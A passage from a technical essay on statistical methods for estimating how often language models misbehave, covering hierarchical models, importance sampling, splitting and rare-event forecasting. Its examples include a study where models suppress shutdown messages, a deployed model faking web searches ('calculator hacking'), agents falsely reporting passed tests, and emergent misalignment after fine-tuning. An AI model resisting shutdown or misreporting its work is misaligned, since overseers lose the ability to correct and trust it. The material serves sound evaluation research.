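This is a weighted average of the prompt's own frequency and the overall mean, with a weight of $R/(R + \alpha + \beta)$ on the frequency, so the estimate for a prompt with few samples moves further towards the mean. Statisticians call this partial pooling, which *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) describes as a compromise between giving every group the same estimate and estimating each group separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives the equivalent for normally distributed scores, where the weight on a group's own result is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance.

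The false-report example has a mean of 4.9% and an intraclass correlation of 0.29, which correspond to $\alpha \approx 0.12$ and $\beta \approx 2.29$. The last column of the table shows what an evaluator would conclude if they knew that every prompt's rate was either 1% or 40%, in the proportions given.

| False reports in 10 samples | Raw frequency | Beta-binomial estimate | Estimate with the true distribution |
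|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 40% | 33% | 40% |

Partial pooling corrects the implausible estimate of zero. But when some prompts have rates near 1% and others near 40%, a single false report in ten samples nearly always comes from a 1% prompt. The beta-binomial can't represent these two groups, because no Beta distribution has separate peaks at 1% and 40%. Plotting the prompts' frequencies before choosing a model would usually reveal the gap between the groups, given enough samples per prompt.

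Hierarchical logistic models can describe more levels, such as prompts within topics within domains. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a software package for them from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their simplest example, domain $j$ has $x_j$ correct answers out of $n_j$:

$$x_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \text{Normal}(m, s)$$

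Converting a probability to log-odds turns a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any value. The overall mean $m$ and the spread $s$ have their own prior distributions, and the software estimates all the parameters together.

Luettgau and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of them are reasoning answers, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. They call the pooled figure an overestimate, but which figure is right depends on the user's mix of requests. The pooled figure is right if that mix matches the data, and the midpoint is right if the requests are split equally between coding and reasoning.

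The prior for $s$ puts 95% of its weight on values below 0.2, but the two domains turned out to be 1.8 apart in log-odds. The 8,000 answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but with only ten answers per domain, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together and hidden a real difference. Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical models especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the choice of prior matters most. They also advise checking what a prior implies before fitting the model.

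*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simpler methods. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap over clusters. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but a strong prior can also make an estimate stable without making it accurate.

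### Repeated attempts when rates are unequal

The formula for at least one event in $k$ samples, $1-(1-p)^k$, applies to a single prompt. With the average rate in place of $p$, it overstates the share of prompts that will show the behaviour, again because the curve flattens:

$$E\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big] \le 1-(1-\mu)^k$$

In the false-report example, 99% of prompts would produce a false report within 100 samples if they all had the average rate of 4.9%. The true share is 67%, made up of all the prompts with a 40% rate and 63% of the others.

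The formula with the average is correct, however, if each of the 100 uses involves a new prompt drawn at random from the population. Someone who presses "regenerate" 100 times therefore faces a different risk from a company that uses the same model to handle 100 different requests. The company's chance of at least one false report is 63% with either of the two models at the start of this section.

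The average rate and the intraclass correlation together still don't determine how many prompts will show at least one false report. The beta-binomial fitted above has the same mean and correlation as the true distribution. With ten samples per prompt, it predicts that 20% of prompts will show a false report, close to the true 19%. With 100 samples, it predicts 38% instead of 67%, because it gives many prompts rates far below 1%. An evaluator with ten samples of each prompt can average the single-prompt estimator over prompts for any $k$ up to ten. For larger $k$, the answer depends heavily on how the rates are distributed near zero.

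For a given average success rate, unequal rates raise the chance that all k attempts succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. A model that always passes half its tasks and always fails the rest will pass all of eight attempts on 50% of tasks, while one with a 50% chance on every task will do so on about 0.4%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives error bars for pass^k, pass@k and the mean, and separates the randomness of each run from differences between tasks.

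### Measuring changes in a rate

When researchers write prompts by hand, the average rate across them depends on which prompts they wrote. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for measuring how a rate changes when one feature of the prompt changes. In their study at the UK AI Security Institute, they collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. Each environment lets the model engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", such as suppressing a message that recommends switching the model off. They varied 12 factors independently and at random, including whether the model's goals conflict with those of the people in the scenario, whether someone will review its actions, and the date.

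They argue that an absolute rate often fits several explanations. If a model interferes with its own shutdown, it may tend to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that could get it to do almost anything. Removing the threat to the model and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged helps to distinguish these explanations. A low rate of interference could come from a weaker tendency to preserve itself or from a general reluctance to interfere with people's processes, and these predict different behaviour in other situations.

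The analysis is a logistic regression. For model $M$ in environment $E$, with factor values $F_1, \dots, F_{12}$,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

The intercept $b_{M,E}$ gives each combination of model and environment its own base rate. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool several models or environments, they keep the effects $c_i$ the same for all of them. An effect on the log-odds scale corresponds to an odds ratio, and a ratio of 2 is roughly a rise from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98%. They prefer odds ratios to differences in percentage points, which would treat a rise from 1% to 5% as equal to one from 50% to 54%.

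Fitting each combination of model and environment separately tests whether an effect is the same everywhere. Across all 253 combinations, a stated goal or a goal conflict had an effect in the expected direction in 92% of the cases where it made a clear difference. Other factors, such as whether anyone would review the model's actions, were much less consistent, so a single pooled effect for one of these factors can hide opposite effects in different environments.

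To turn an odds ratio into a change in the average rate, an evaluator needs the base rates, which a test built to provoke the behaviour measures worst. Suppose a change doubles the odds on every prompt, and half the prompts start at 1% and half at 50%. The average rate rises from 25.5% to 34.3%, an odds ratio of only about 1.5.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that the first versions of their environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they changed the environments until it appeared. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis. If an evaluator tunes a scenario that contains a threat until the behaviour appears, and then removes the threat, the rate of the behaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the evaluator tuned only the version with the threat.

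The selection also inflates the estimated rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 versions of a prompt, all with a true rate of 2%, and takes 20 samples of each. There is a 95% chance that the version with the highest observed rate will show the behaviour in at least 10% of its samples. Drawing new samples from that version corrects this error. But if the versions really differ, no number of new samples will turn its rate into an average over ordinary prompts.

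Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each change on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons between factors fairer, but they acknowledge that the effects may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Rewording the same request

Prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can also have different rates. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword problems from three benchmarks about 20 times each, and had another model check that the correct answer stayed the same. They then gave the original and every reworded version once to each of eight open-weights models at temperature zero.

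On average, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every wording. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K as originally worded, 99.2% in at least one wording and 38.2% in every wording.

The gap between best and worst case makes the effect of wording look larger than it is for a typical request. With the original prompt and 20 rewordings, a model with an independent 95.5% chance of success on each would solve only 38% of problems under every wording. Phi-4's worst case is therefore roughly what we would expect if rewording left its average accuracy unchanged and failures occurred independently across wordings. More rewordings would lower the worst case further. The average over wordings and the variance between them are more useful for estimating a propensity, because they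 don't depend on how many wordings the evaluator tried.

Some of the failures may also come from the method. The rewordings include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and Thakur and colleagues had no people check whether the meaning stayed the same. Replacing the models that wrote, checked and scored the rewordings lowered the share of problems that went from right to wrong from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, although the ranking of the eight models by fragility hardly changed. The evidence that wording has systematic effects is better, because different models largely agreed on which kinds of rewording turned the most right answers wrong.

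An evaluator can treat wording as another level of the hierarchy. For $N$ requests, with $W$ wordings of each and $R$ samples of each wording, the variance of the average rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_{\text{request}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{wording}}^2}{W} + \frac{\mu_w}{WR}\right)$$

Taking one sample from each of a hundred wordings reduces both the middle and last terms a hundredfold, whereas taking a hundred samples from one wording leaves the middle term unchanged. Using many wordings takes little more work if a model writes the rewordings and someone checks them.

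### Taking the prompts from real use

All these formulas assume a population of prompts, which someone has to choose. Software engineers describe such a population with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will receive in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models by weighting each domain's failure rate by that domain's share of use. It notes that neither Miller nor HiBayES states an operational profile, though both implicitly assume that the data represent one.

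A company with millions of users can draw prompts from the profile directly. OpenAI announced a method for doing so in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They remove identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, pick user messages uniformly at random, and keep each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model judges whether it shows any of a list of misbehaviours. The forecast is the share of replies that do. After the release, they compare it with the share that the same judge finds in real conversations with the new model.

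Real messages are plentiful, so sampling one reply to each is the efficient way to estimate an average rate. This design can't show how repeated replies to the same message vary, so it would not distinguish the two models at the start of this section. It also gives a rate per message, so people who write more messages have more influence on the result.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the logarithms of the simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts for 20 behaviours before looking at the actual rates. Simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well. The simulation had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 behaviours and showed no overall advantage in the preregistered test.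 Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it had the smaller error for 8. Developers most need forecasts for behaviours that change this much, but the sample is small and nobody knows in advance which behaviours they will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on messages from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors remained even with the right prompts, so they came from differences between the simulated and real serving systems, such as how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

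The population also changes. Rates often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The sample also left out business customers, programmers' direct use of the models, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so a forecast based on it provides little information about those uses.

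Outside evaluators don't have these private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviours from rare ones, but not to detect a doubling in a rate. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, since its conversations were with OpenAI's.

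Random sampling from real use also tends to miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

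## Estimating the probability of rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies will almost never appear in an ordinary evaluation, but users of a popular service will see it every day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, such a behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day.

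### What direct sampling costs

The relative standard error of an estimate is its standard error divided by the true rate. For $n$ i.i.d. samples it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A relative standard error of 10% requires an expected number of events, $np$, of about 100, however rare the behaviour is. A rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 10 million samples. For a rate of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the number at about $10^{11}$ in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. An upper bound takes fewer samples. By the rule of three, 300,000 samples without an event are enough to bound the rate at 1 in 100,000.

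The judge's false alarms can also outnumber the real events. If the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 honest replies, 10 million samples containing 100 real events will also produce about 1,000 false alarms. More efficient sampling doesn't fix this, because it only estimates the probability of a flagged reply with less compute.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behaviour a single sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0%. Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge that labelled replies as harmful, since a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one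 flag on 63% of requests.

### Rare replies and rare prompts

An overall rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt triggers the behaviour in one in a million replies, or that one prompt in a million triggers it every time. An evaluator can look for the behaviour by sampling many replies to any prompt in the first case, but has to search for the rare prompts in the second.

In real models, a harmful reply can be rare for one wording of a request and common for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests 25 times each, without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling supported the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B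 gave a harmful reply within 100 samples to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

### Importance sampling

To measure a rare reply to a fixed prompt, an evaluator can sample from a different model that produces it often, and then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of reply $y$ under the model being tested (the target), and $Q(y)$ its probability under the other model (the proposal). If $B$ is the set of replies that show the behaviour, multiplying and dividing by $Q(y)$ gives

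$$p = \sum_{y \in B} P(y) = \sum_{y \in B} Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The last expression is an average over replies from the proposal, where a reply in $B$ counts as its weight $w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$ and any other reply counts as zero. The estimate from $n$ replies is therefore

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i \in B]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i \in B]$ is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every reply in $B$ that the target can. Calculating a weight means multiplying the ratios of the two models' probabilities for every token, so the evaluator needs those probabilities as well as the text.

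In the two-token example, the coding agent made false reports 15.7% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 32% at temperature 1. Someone could estimate the 15.7% rate from samples at temperature 1 by counting each "Tests passed" as 0.355 of a false report and each "All passed" as 0.597. These replies have probabilities of 0.14 and 0.18 at temperature 1, so the estimate averages $0.14 \times 0.355 + 0.18 \times 0.597 = 0.157$.

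The savings are much larger for rare behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.0001 under the target and 0.1 under the proposal, and that the proposal makes every reply in $B$ exactly 1,000 times as likely. Each weight is then 0.001. About 100 of 1,000 samples will show the behaviour, which gives an estimate of $100 \times 0.001/1{,}000 = 0.0001$. Its standard error is

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0000095$$

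or 9.5% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million samples to do as well.

### When the proposal misses part of the behaviour

Proposals rarely raise the probability of every relevant reply by the same factor. Suppose the agent can make a false report either by inventing a test result or by misquoting a real one, and each has a probability of 0.00005 under the target. The table compares four ways to draw 1,000 samples.

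| Samples come from | Invented result | Misquoted result | Usual estimate | Equivalent number of direct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 | 1,000 |
| An even proposal | 0.05 | 0.05 | about 0.0001 | 1.1 million |
| A lopsided proposal | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | about 0.00005 | 4,000 |
| A proposal that never misquotes | 0.1 | 0 | about 0.00005 | none: more samples don't help |

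The proposal that never misquotes gives an estimate of half the true rate, with a standard error of only 0.000005, so the evaluator would publish a narrow interval that excludes the right answer. The lopsided proposal is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average to the true rate over many evaluations, but hardly any single estimate would be close. In 90% of evaluations it would produce no misquoted result, and these would look the same as evaluations with the first proposal. In most of the others, a single misquoted result with a weight of 0.5 would push the estimate up to about 0.00055.

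Yang and colleagues express this in a formula for the variance. If $r$ is the rate of the behaviour under the proposal, then

$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right], \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{y \in B}\frac{P(y \mid B)^2}{Q(y \mid B)} - 1$$

The first term falls as the behaviour becomes more common under the proposal. The second term is zero if the proposal preserves the relative probabilities of the replies in $B$, and grows when it underweights some of them. For the lopsided proposal, $\chi^2$ is about 249.

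The evaluator can't reliably estimate $\chi^2$ from the samples, because the proposal seldom produces the replies that contribute most to it. The same problem affects the effective sample size, a common check on how uneven the weights are. If all the false reports in a batch are invented results with equal weights, the effective sample size computed from them is as large as it can be, even if the batch is missing other kinds of false report with much larger weights.

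One safeguard is to draw a share $\alpha$ of the samples from the target and treat the mixture as the proposal. No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$, so the evaluator never needs more than $1/\alpha$ times as many samples as with direct sampling. However, the samples will probably still miss the form of the behaviour that the original proposal leaves out. If half of the 1,000 samples come from the target, the chance that any of them contains a misquoted result is only about 2.5%.

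### Savings on harmful replies

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by altering the target model so that it produces the unwanted behaviour more often, then blending the result with the original so that every reply remains possible. They then use a tenth of the requests to choose the version that should give the most precise estimates.

For most StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct samples. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report that weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with the largest reduction for the rarest behaviour. They also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, using sets of 20 ordinary but leading questions.

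The direct estimates are too imprecise to check the smallest probabilities. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference set of 10,000 samples contains one event on average. Even if ten events occur, giving an estimated rate of 0.1%, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also had to exclude from the comparison every request for which direct sampling found no harmful reply, which was 73% of requests for Phi-4. Their estimate of five in a trillion for one such request is therefore unconfirmed.

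### A test with known answers

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately. Their main event is the appearance of a particular token $v$ anywhere in a reply of $L$ tokens. They let the model write an ordinary reply and, at each position until $v$ appears, record the probability that $v$ would come next:

$$\hat p_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}]$$

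Here $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$. Each term, averaged over replies, is the probability that $v$ first appears at position $\ell$, so the sum averages to the probability that $v$ appears at all. Every reply contributes information, even if $v$ appears in none of them.

In the two-token example, this means recording the probability of "passed" after the first token (0.2 or 0.6) instead of counting false reports. The average is again 0.32, but reaching the same precision takes only about a sixth as many samples. Evaluators could do this whenever a behaviour always begins with one identifiable token, such as the name of a forbidden tool.

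Yang and colleagues used these references to test 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. They propose training a copy of the target model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The training signal can be something that accompanies the event, so their method doesn't need examples of the event itself, whereas Angell and colleagues' method does.

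A method's efficiency can be measured by how many samples it needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. In a test on ten events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token replies, this took about 1,100 weighted samples on average, compared with 92 million direct samples. Including the training of the proposal distribution, the gain was still about 950-fold.

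Training uses more computation than it saves when the event is only moderately rare. The next table gives results for GPT-2 Small on events in which three particular words appear in a set order within ten tokens.

| Probability of the event | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Gain after counting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
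| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

A factor of ten is a loose standard. The direct sample counts in the table are about $3/p$, just enough to see at least one event with 95% probability. Estimating $p$ with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 33 times as many samples.

After counting training, the largest gain was 35-fold for such ordered events but only 11-fold when the three words could come in any order, presumably because the proposal then has to cover more forms of the event. Serious misbehaviour by an agent can take far more forms than three words can. Yang and colleagues also used small models and short replies, and gave their method informative training signals. Their results are good evidence that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but not that it can yet do so for behaviour such as deception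 in a long agent run.

The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* makes small changes to whole replies and favours those that score higher for the behaviour. Yang and colleagues compared it with a competing method they had developed, using events they chose. They report that it estimated moderately frequent events accurately but found none with a probability below about $10^{-5}$, even with 1.38 times as much computation as theirs.

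### Splitting promising replies

Liu and colleagues use only the target model. They start many replies, pause them at checkpoints, and sample more continuations of those that seem likely to end in the behaviour. They adapt this method, a form of splitting, from simulations of molecules.

Suppose the model has begun eight replies, each with a weight of 1/8. At the first checkpoint, seven look ordinary and one seems to be heading for a false report. The software draws four replies at random from the seven ordinary ones and divides that group's total weight of 7/8 equally among them, giving each 7/32. It also makes four copies of the suspect reply, each with a weight of 1/32. The model then continues all eight with fresh random numbers. If two of the four copies end in a false report and no other reply does, the estimated probability of a false report is $2/32$, or 6.25%.

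The estimate is unbiased for any grouping of the replies, because the weight carried forward from each unfinished reply equals, on average, its original weight. Poor grouping only means that more samples are needed for the same precision. Liu and colleagues first group replies by the model's internal activations, which can help predict how a reply will end, and later by the judge's score for the text so far.

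The main test of the splitting method used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and the rare event was a toxic story. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The test included 40 runs of the splitting method, with 14,336 samples each. The best grouping made the method about 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. With the judge's score alone, it was 0.38 times as efficient, and with random groups 0.18 times. A typical run was still very imprecise, since the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, more than the rate itself.

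Liu and colleagues emphasise that the average over all runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference for the better groupings. That closeness is partly luck, because the reference contains only about 13 events, which gives it a relative standard error of 28%, and the average of 40 runs is uncertain by about 25%.

Copies within a run start with the same words, so evaluators should count each run as one observation, as they would count a group of agents that share a message board.

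Splitting has a clear advantage when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score needed to count as an event, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and reused the old samples. The splitting estimates were off by 1% to 14%. The estimates from the two methods that use proposals, including the one by Angell and colleagues, were about 60% too low, because their proposals were designed for the original event and seldom produced the newly included stories.

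### Forecasting the worst prompt

When the rate varies between prompts, an evaluator may want to know how bad the worst prompt will be after release. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts on which the behaviour has a probability of at most $\tau$. If $n$ new prompts are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a rate above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

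Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They estimated $F$ from a random 30% and used it to predict the worst rates among the rest, with good results. But the split put different wordings of the same request on both sides, so they predicted the effect of new wordings rather than new requests. Keeping all the wordings of a request on the same side would have made the test harder.

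The formula also needs an estimate of $F$ beyond the worst prompt in the evaluation. If no tested prompt exceeds $\tau$, the observed share is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any $n$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, fills the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each prompt's probability $p_i$ to a score

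$$\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$$

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $b - a\psi$. They fit the line to the highest scores in the evaluation. The worst of $n$ prompts should lie near the point where the share above it is $1/n$. Solving for its probability $p_{(n)}$ gives

$$-\ln p_{(n)} = e^{-b/a}\, n^{-1/a}$$

so each tenfold rise in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln p_{(n)}$ by the same factor.

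Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a rate of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the worst rate has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold rise in the number of prompts, the worst rate will be about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. These forecasts are sensitive to the fit. If the second rate were three times as high, the forecast for a million prompts would be 19%, and if it were a third as high, the forecast would be 1.4%.

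Jones and colleagues report success in forecasting behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, for sets of queries up to a thousand times larger than the ones they used for the fit.

Errors can still come from the input probabilities. Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues found repeated sampling took too much computation and used the probability of a specific, hand-written reply instead. A model can give the same harmful answer in many other wordings, so this can greatly understate the behaviour's probability. If the understatement differs between prompts, it also changes the slope of the line. Importance sampling could supply better inputs.

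A more basic problem is that the straight line describes only the kinds of prompts in the evaluation. Suppose one user in 100,000 pastes in text that always defeats the model's safeguards. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such text, and the other prompts provide no evidence that it exists.

### Approaching a rare prompt in stages

An evaluator can search for rare prompts while tracking their probability, instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap. The method needs a behaviour that varies by degree. The paper's main example is reply length, since extremely long replies waste computing power.

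The method draws 1,000 prompts at random and finds the length that the longest tenth of the replies exceed. It keeps those 100 prompts and makes small random changes to them to produce 900 more. If a changed prompt's reply falls below the threshold, the method repeats the previous prompt instead. The result is a sample of prompts from the top tenth, and the longest tenth of their replies sets the next threshold. If $k$ stages each keep a tenth, and a fraction $f$ of the last set reaches the target length, the estimate is

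$$\hat p = 0.1^k \times f$$

Three stages and a final fraction of 0.3 give an estimated probability of $0.1^3 \times 0.3 = 0.0003$. This takes $1{,}000 + 3 \times 900 = 3{,}700$ prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would find about one event. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the relative standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need over 100,000 prompts for the same precision. The real error is larger because many prompts are slight variations of each other.

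Eshra and colleagues sent such prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and estimated how often the output, including its hidden reasoning, reached 20,000 tokens. After intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, the final estimate was 0.000335. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 0.013 after a single intermediate stage. The derivation assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply, which was true of the open-weights models because they used greedy decoding. The two commercial models sampled their replies, so a prompt could pass a threshold once by chance and fail it the next time.

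To check the method, they ran it five times in each of four set-ups and compared the average for each set-up with an estimate from direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals of the corresponding direct estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

The prompts are artificial. The method draws 200 random numbers and uses a small language model's representation of its vocabulary to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Using a different small model produces different strings, and this changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Developers can use the figures to compare models on the same artificial prompts, but estimating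 the rate for real users requires prompts from real use.

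## Fine-tuning and changes of model version

The methods so far estimate a rate for one set of weights. If a developer trains the model further, even for a few steps, the result is a new checkpoint with its own propensity. Suppose an evaluator takes $n_A$ samples before an update and $n_B$ after it, and finds $s_A$ and $s_B$ events. Like replies to two different prompts, these samples are exchangeable within each checkpoint but not across the two, because the rates may differ. The probability of a particular series of results is

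$$\iint \theta_A^{s_A}(1-\theta_A)^{n_A-s_A}\;\theta_B^{s_B}(1-\theta_B)^{n_B-s_B}\;d\mu(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Here $\mu$ describes what the evaluator believes about both rates together. If they are certain that the update left the rate unchanged, $\mu$ puts all its weight on $\theta_A = \theta_B$ and they can pool the samples. If they think the old rate says nothing about the new one, $\mu$ treats the two as independent and the old samples are useless. Most real cases lie in between. (All this assumes that the evaluator knows which checkpoint produced each sample, which an unannounced change by the provider would prevent.)

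### Why narrow training moves other rates

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one topic changes the weights that it uses for all the others. Suppose a developer takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to make reply $y$ to prompt $x$ more likely. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other reply $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ changes by

$$\eta\;\nabla_w \log P(y \mid x)\cdot\nabla_w \log P(y' \mid x')$$

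where $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. Plain fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the training examples and has no term that holds its other behaviour in place.

An update can change the rate of a rare behaviour by a large factor. If it adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful reply on every prompt, a rate of 50% roughly doubles, to 95%, but a rate of 0.1% rises about twentyfold, to 2%.

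### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks with insecure answers, and the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment rate in the original study was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

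Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and got a rate of 7.5% on the eight questions after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. With about 800 answers, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the gap between 7.5% and the original 20%. The gap could come from a different training run, a different judge or changes in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

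They also ran other tests, most of them on the untuned model as well. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test of GPT-4o | Untuned | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Alignment of completed sentences | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusal of harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

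On the truthfulness test, the insecure-code model scored 12 points below the untuned model and 19.5 points below the secure-code model. The 12-point gap estimates the effect of the whole fine-tuning on GPT-4o. The 19.5-point gap isolates the effect of the insecure answers, and it is larger because training on secure code raised the score. A developer deciding whether a fine-tuned model is safe to release needs the comparison with the untuned model.

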